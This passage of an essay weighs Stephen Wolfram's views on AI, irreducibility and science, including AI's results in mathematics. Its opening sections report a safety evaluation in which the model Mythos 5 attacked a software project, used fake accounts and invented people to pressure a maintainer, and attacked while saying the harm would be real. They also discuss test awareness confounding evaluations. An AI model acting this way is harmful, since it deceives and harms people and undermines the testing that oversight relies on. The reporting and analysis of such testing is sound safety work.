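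AISI's researchers did not initially know when the model understood that its actions had real effects, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

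The incident fits Wolfram's warning that capable AIs will do unexpected and unwanted things, but it is not evidence that irreducibility was the cause. The misconduct occurred in nine of 43 runs (21%), often enough to estimate its rate. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%. Ruling out misconduct through testing is much harder. If all 43 runs had been clean, the true rate could still have been about 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, and the result would apply only to similar conditions.

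Running a copy of a model somewhere harmless may give a misleadingly good result if the model recognises that it is being tested. Newer models behaved better in the exercise, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Wolfram also told Reason that a society of AIs is more stable than a single dominant one. That stability depends on the AIs having different faults, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

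### Weather, suggestions and alien minds

Keating's comparison with the weather, which Wolfram called a complicated case, resembles one Wolfram had used himself. In his 2023 essay, he expects people to live alongside AIs as they live alongside nature, with surprises like "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age", and to arrange their civilisation so that these don't matter too much. This is partly right, since builders can make a roof that withstands a hurricane without knowing when the next one will come. But an AI can look for ways around a safeguard, which a hurricane can't do. Mythos 5, for example, tried to get round a maintainer's judgement by inventing other people who seemed to disagree with it. Unlike with hurricanes, people also choose how to train an AI and what access to give it.

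Keating also asked whether AIs might be "prompting us" while we assume we are in control. Wolfram answered that people are lazy. He stopped thinking about routes early on and just followed his GPS, and he expects a similar "auto suggest for life". He thinks AIs will take over this way, rather than by rounding people up with autonomous weapons. In 2023 he had gone further and imagined direct connections to the brain that could make people "puppets of the AI".

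This deference also matters for his main argument, because a person who checks each suggestion can catch a surprising one before it does any damage. Following a GPS is a mild example, since a driver soon notices a road that isn't there, but bad advice about a career or a marriage may not show for years. Laziness is only part of the problem, because more AIs now work as agents. Mythos 5 was acting on its own when it attacked the software project.

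At the end of the episode, Keating asked whether AIs have minds like ours or are a kind of alien that people have made. Wolfram said that alien minds are easy to make, because almost any program picked at random will compute in ways that are in some sense mind-like but mean nothing to people, much as nature does. He said the achievement of modern AI is to make minds "aligned enough with us" that people think what those minds do is worth doing.

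This is a much weaker sense of alignment than the one that matters for safety. Training on human writing has made LLMs far easier to understand than a random cellular automaton. But fake accounts and social pressure are familiar human tricks that a model can use because it has learned so much from people.

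## What AI can do for science

In the August 2025 episode of Into the Impossible, Keating gave Wolfram two reasons to doubt that bigger AI systems will lead to deeper science. The first was that whales have bigger brains than people but don't build rockets. The second was that LLMs have become so good at one kind of reasoning that science might get stuck with it.

### Whales and processors

The line about rockets comes from Keating's introduction. In the conversation, he observed that AI companies keep wanting more processors, as if bigger were always better. But sperm whales have brains six times the size of ours, and Einstein's was reportedly a little smaller than average.

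Wolfram answered indirectly, by describing the brain. It receives signals from millions of receptors in the eyes and skin, and decides what to do next roughly ten times a second. He suspects that this began when organisms first moved around, because an animal can't go left and right at once. On this account, a brain mostly discards information, and a larger one does not necessarily understand more.

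Wolfram gives a fuller answer in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the May 2025 essay that prompted the episode. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while an artificial neural network can easily form millions of internal "concepts", most of which have no name. A bigger brain might handle more concepts, follow more deeply nested sentences and control more moving parts. He notes that people never managed to fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying. In his terms, a bigger brain could use more pockets of reducibility, but it still could not overcome irreducibility in the end.

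In the essay, Wolfram also writes that cats and dogs may lack language partly because they don't "have the hardware" to talk. Missing hardware is a better explanation for the whales. A whale has no hands and cannot light a fire under water, so even a brilliant one could not smelt metal.

The comparison with processors has another weakness. The whale has only a larger network, while AI companies use processors to build larger networks, train them on more text, let them write more steps before answering and run many copies at once. Wolfram estimates that the computation needed for training is roughly the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a network ten times larger with ten times the text needs a hundred times the computation.

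### Keating's "prison"

Keating called his second worry "Sam Altman's prison", after the head of OpenAI. LLMs run on graphics chips (GPUs), which turned out to suit conversation very well, though nobody designed them for it. He wondered whether this success could leave science unable to find new laws of nature, such as one that unites quantum mechanics with gravity.

Wolfram first answered a different question, whether computation is just the fashion of the age, by saying that universal machines are the most fundamental level one can reach. His answer also implies that the chips don't confine anyone, because a GPU can simulate a fluid or run rule 30 as well as it can run an LLM. But it doesn't address money and attention, since a field can use all its universal machines for the same thing. Wolfram gave Keating's view some support when he said, in his remarks on Newton, that sciences tend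 to form around the questions their methods can answer.

Wolfram agreed that there is a prison for LLMs, but said it is the one "of what human minds deal with". Science turns nature into narratives that finite minds can follow, and those narratives depend on the kind of mind. He said "dog physics" would be about things people barely notice. LLMs share many of our limits because people built them to resemble human minds, so the way out is formal computation, which can go far beyond what anyone can think through unaided.

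In his March 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram gives examples from his own work. In 1981 he had a computer run all the rules of the simplest kind of cellular automaton. He expected simple behaviour but found rule 30, whose behaviour is complex. In 2000 he searched systematically for the shortest axiom system for logic. The simplest one known used nine NAND operations (NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1), and the search found a single axiom with six. The computer reached both results without understanding them, because it tried possibilities that a person would have dismissed.

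New instruments can also help science get past human limits. In Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM March 6 2026 Transcript* (2026), he says there are almost certainly branches of science that people cannot discover without new senses, and compares the effect of the telescope and the microscope. A neural network trained on molecules instead of human writing can be such an instrument. Wolfram thinks that networks that predict how proteins fold have probably found regularities nobody knew about. His point that LLMs share our limits therefore applies less well to AI in general.

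### "Inevitably and firmly no"

In the 2024 essay, Wolfram mainly asks whether AI can answer all the remaining scientific questions. His answer is "inevitably and firmly no", because some answers take an irreducible amount of computation that no AI can shortcut. Human scientists with supercomputers can't answer all of these questions either, so his "no" leaves open whether AI could do everything that human scientists do.

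Wolfram ran several small experiments to test whether neural networks can find shortcuts for themselves. In the simplest, he trained a small network on part of a sine curve, like the motion of a weight on a spring, and had it continue the curve. The network reproduced the part it had seen but got the rest wrong. Longer training and larger networks did not solve the problem. Changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's combined input into its output, changed only the shape of the error.

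A common activation function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. A network that uses it can draw only a line with a finite number of bends. After the last bend the line is straight, so it cannot keep going up and down as a sine wave does. Wolfram grants that a network trained on many trigonometric functions would continue the curve correctly, but he calls that pattern matching. A student who recognises a sine wave from a textbook could also be said to be matching patterns.

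For a harder test, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of each pattern and had to predict the bottom half. It usually got simple patterns right but complicated ones only "vaguely right", and further training seemed unlikely to help much. Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility, but that may not be the whole explanation. One step of a simple cellular automaton takes only a couple of layers, so a network this deep could in principle compute many steps in turn without a shortcut, but training did not find that solution.

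Another network learned from sample solutions to the three-body problem, which is to calculate the paths of three masses that attract each other by gravity. It did fairly well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. Wolfram counts the failure as further evidence that the problem is irreducible. This is weak evidence, because a network can also fail when it has too few examples or an unsuitable design.

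These tests used 2024 methods on small networks, none of which could write out its working or call other software. Wolfram wrote that later innovations might dramatically improve the results and could conceivably change his overall conclusions. He already expected AI to be useful wherever a roughly right answer is enough, such as in picking out promising candidates or suggesting questions to explore.

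### Old experiments and new theories

Wolfram told Keating that he was already using LLMs to help search the physics literature, which by his count contains around a million papers. He wants to know whether some odd result from 30 or 50 years ago is a sign of an effect that his own theory predicts. If so, nobody would have to spend $100 million on a new experiment.

His precedent is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles jiggling in water, and Wolfram said it took until about 1900 for people to realise that this showed molecules exist. The decisive work came slightly later. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far such a particle should drift along a line in time *t*:

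average squared distance = 2*Dt*, where *D* = *RT* / (6π*ηaN*)

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water, *a* the particle's radius and *N* the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity. Everything except *N* can be measured, so the jiggling gives a value for *N*. A few years later, Jean Perrin's experiments produced a value that agreed with those from other methods.

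Wolfram's search would need a prediction about as exact as Einstein's. If one paper in a thousand reports something unexplained, and a theory is loose enough to fit 5% of such oddities by chance, an LLM searching a million papers would find about 50 "confirmations" even if the theory were false. Although the LLM can do the reading, the exact prediction has to come from the theory. In a question session in May 2026, Wolfram said it is "a very long road" from the theory's underlying structure to something an experiment can show.

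### Medicine and immortality

When Keating asked which problem he would give to the most powerful computer in the universe, Wolfram's first example was human immortality. He thinks it will be very difficult because the body is full of irreducible computation, so a disturbance has effects that nobody can foresee, and medicine has to find a second disturbance that corrects them. Current drugs are crude tools for this. Doctors send a molecule everywhere in the body and hope it binds to the right things, whereas the immune system intervenes more precisely.

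This explains why medicine is hard, but treatment often needs much less than a full prediction. Vitamin C cures scurvy whatever else is happening in the patient's cells. Doctors can also measure, adjust and measure again, as an insulin pump does with blood sugar. Each adjustment needs only a short forecast, because errors can be corrected after the next measurement. Ageing may have no treatment target as simple as blood sugar, but irreducibility doesn't show that it has no target at all.

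In the May 2026 session, Wolfram was more hopeful about paralysis. He guessed that electronics could one day carry signals across a broken spinal cord. The hard part is knowing which nerve fibre does what. He suggested a patient could try to move a knee while a machine-learning system looked for the matching signal. Such a match would be a pocket of reducibility in the brain, which the system could find without predicting the whole brain.

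### Navier–Stokes

Wolfram spoke with Keating a year before AI's best-known results in mathematics, so the comparisons between his claims and those results are not his. He has since written about the subject in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, an essay dated 28 September 2026 and listed on his *Artificial Intelligence* page.

In 2024 he compared finding a proof to finding a route, and tested the idea on strings of letters. One rule turns an A into BBB, another turns BB into an A, and the task was to get from A to BABA. A transformer that wrote out whole routes sometimes made illegal moves. A second network only estimated how far each legal move would leave it from the goal, and this method reached BABA. (Wolfram writes that it took slightly more steps than the shortest route, but these rules don't allow that. The first rule removes one A and adds three Bs, and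 the second adds one A and removes two Bs, so every route from A to BABA uses the first rule four times and the second five times.)

However, Wolfram wrongly expected irreducibility to make it "hard for AI to help too much" with research mathematics. Fortune (2026) dates AI's rapid advance in mathematics from mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry.

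The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. It concerns the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0

The velocity at each point is **u**, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, *ν* measures the fluid's viscosity, and **f** is an outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up what pushes it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow under a smooth force can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found that it can.

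People supplied an important part of the strategy. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw a way to break the equations using the outside force, **f**, which most experts leave out. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up their approach with Anthropic's models and on 15 August proved blowup for the simpler Euler equations, which have no viscosity. Credit for the later result is in dispute. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. According to Terence Tao, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that needs no outside force.

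"Broad but shallow" is a poor description of systems that can do this. Still, Live Science put the agents' running time at 88 hours, which comes to about a century of agent time if all 10,000 ran throughout. This fits Wolfram's view that hard results take a lot of computation, but not his expectation that AI would be of little help in doing it.

The proof also doesn't provide a shortcut for predicting turbulence, which Wolfram gave Keating as an example of something Newton's methods could not handle. It shows that some flow blows up, but a forecaster needs to know what a particular flow will do next. The mathematics magazine Plus points out that the result doesn't affect the situations in which engineers and forecasters use the equations. Still, simulation alone could never have settled whether a flow blows up, because a computer that follows a flow step by step only reaches finite speeds.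 As with the edges of rule 30, a short argument can settle one question about a system without predicting everything else it does.

If the purpose of science is to produce a narrative that people can follow, such a proof may be only half finished. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians were not learning much from the AI's solution. In May Wolfram had called understanding the bottleneck of science. He had just seen a batch of mostly AI-written material from his own institute, some of it interesting and some useless, and telling them apart took a lot of effort. His 2024 essay explains that a computer can check every step of a proof, but a person needs familiar theorems as landmarks, and a proof through new territory may have none. However, people can add landmarks later, and a proof is valid even if nobody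 enjoys reading it.

### Looking for faster programs

A process is irreducible if no much faster method exists, which is hard to prove. In his January 2026 essay *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram asks "Could there be a faster program for that?" and says that the question is extremely difficult outside special cases. One example is the logic problem 3-SAT, in which the task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three options, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The P versus NP question is whether some method can solve the problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Wolfram saw almost no progress on this question in half a century.

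An AI that found a shortcut would disprove a claim of irreducibility. Wolfram accepts this in his 2024 essay, saying that a network able to solve the three-body problem immediately would have shown the problem to be reducible. An AI's failure to find a shortcut proves much less, because a better system might still find one.

The same caution applies to rule 30, where the failures are mostly those of people. But a faster method for 3-SAT would not necessarily lead to one for rule 30. A clever 3-SAT method can rule out huge numbers of choices without trying them, and rule 30 has no choices to rule out because each row follows from the one before.

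In the January essay, Wolfram looks for answers by experiment, systematically running possible programs. Running every program up to a certain size can show that none of them is faster, but a longer program might still be faster.

### Choosing what to try

Wolfram's 2024 essay gives another reason, largely unrelated to irreducibility, why AI might struggle with science. A network trained on existing papers will tend to look for "more of the same", so he thought AI was unlikely to open up new directions. He also argued that nothing is interesting in itself, because people decide which discoveries matter to them.

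The Navier–Stokes result doesn't test whether AI can open up new directions, because people had already chosen this one. The Clay Mathematics Institute posed the problem in 2000, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already thought of using the outside force. Wolfram did expect LLMs to be useful for research closer to existing work. They could identify gaps in the literature, such as an effect that researchers have studied in one system but never looked for in another, and find similarities between distant fields.

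A program can also learn by trial and error instead of from papers. Wolfram set the goal, a cellular automaton that grows from a single cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps, but nobody designed the rules that reached it. His program started with a random rule, made several copies with one random change each, kept the best and repeated. With three colours, a rule has 27 entries to change, and only one of the runs he shows reached the goal. With four colours there are 64 entries, and more runs succeeded, because a search with more possible changes is less likely to get stuck.

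Another of his results counts against the idea that interest is purely a matter of human choice. He listed the theorems of basic logic in order of increasing complexity and picked out those that do not follow from earlier ones on the list. These were almost exactly the theorems that have names in textbooks. A program could apply this test without knowing anything about people. In richer parts of mathematics, though, no program can always tell whether one theorem follows from others.
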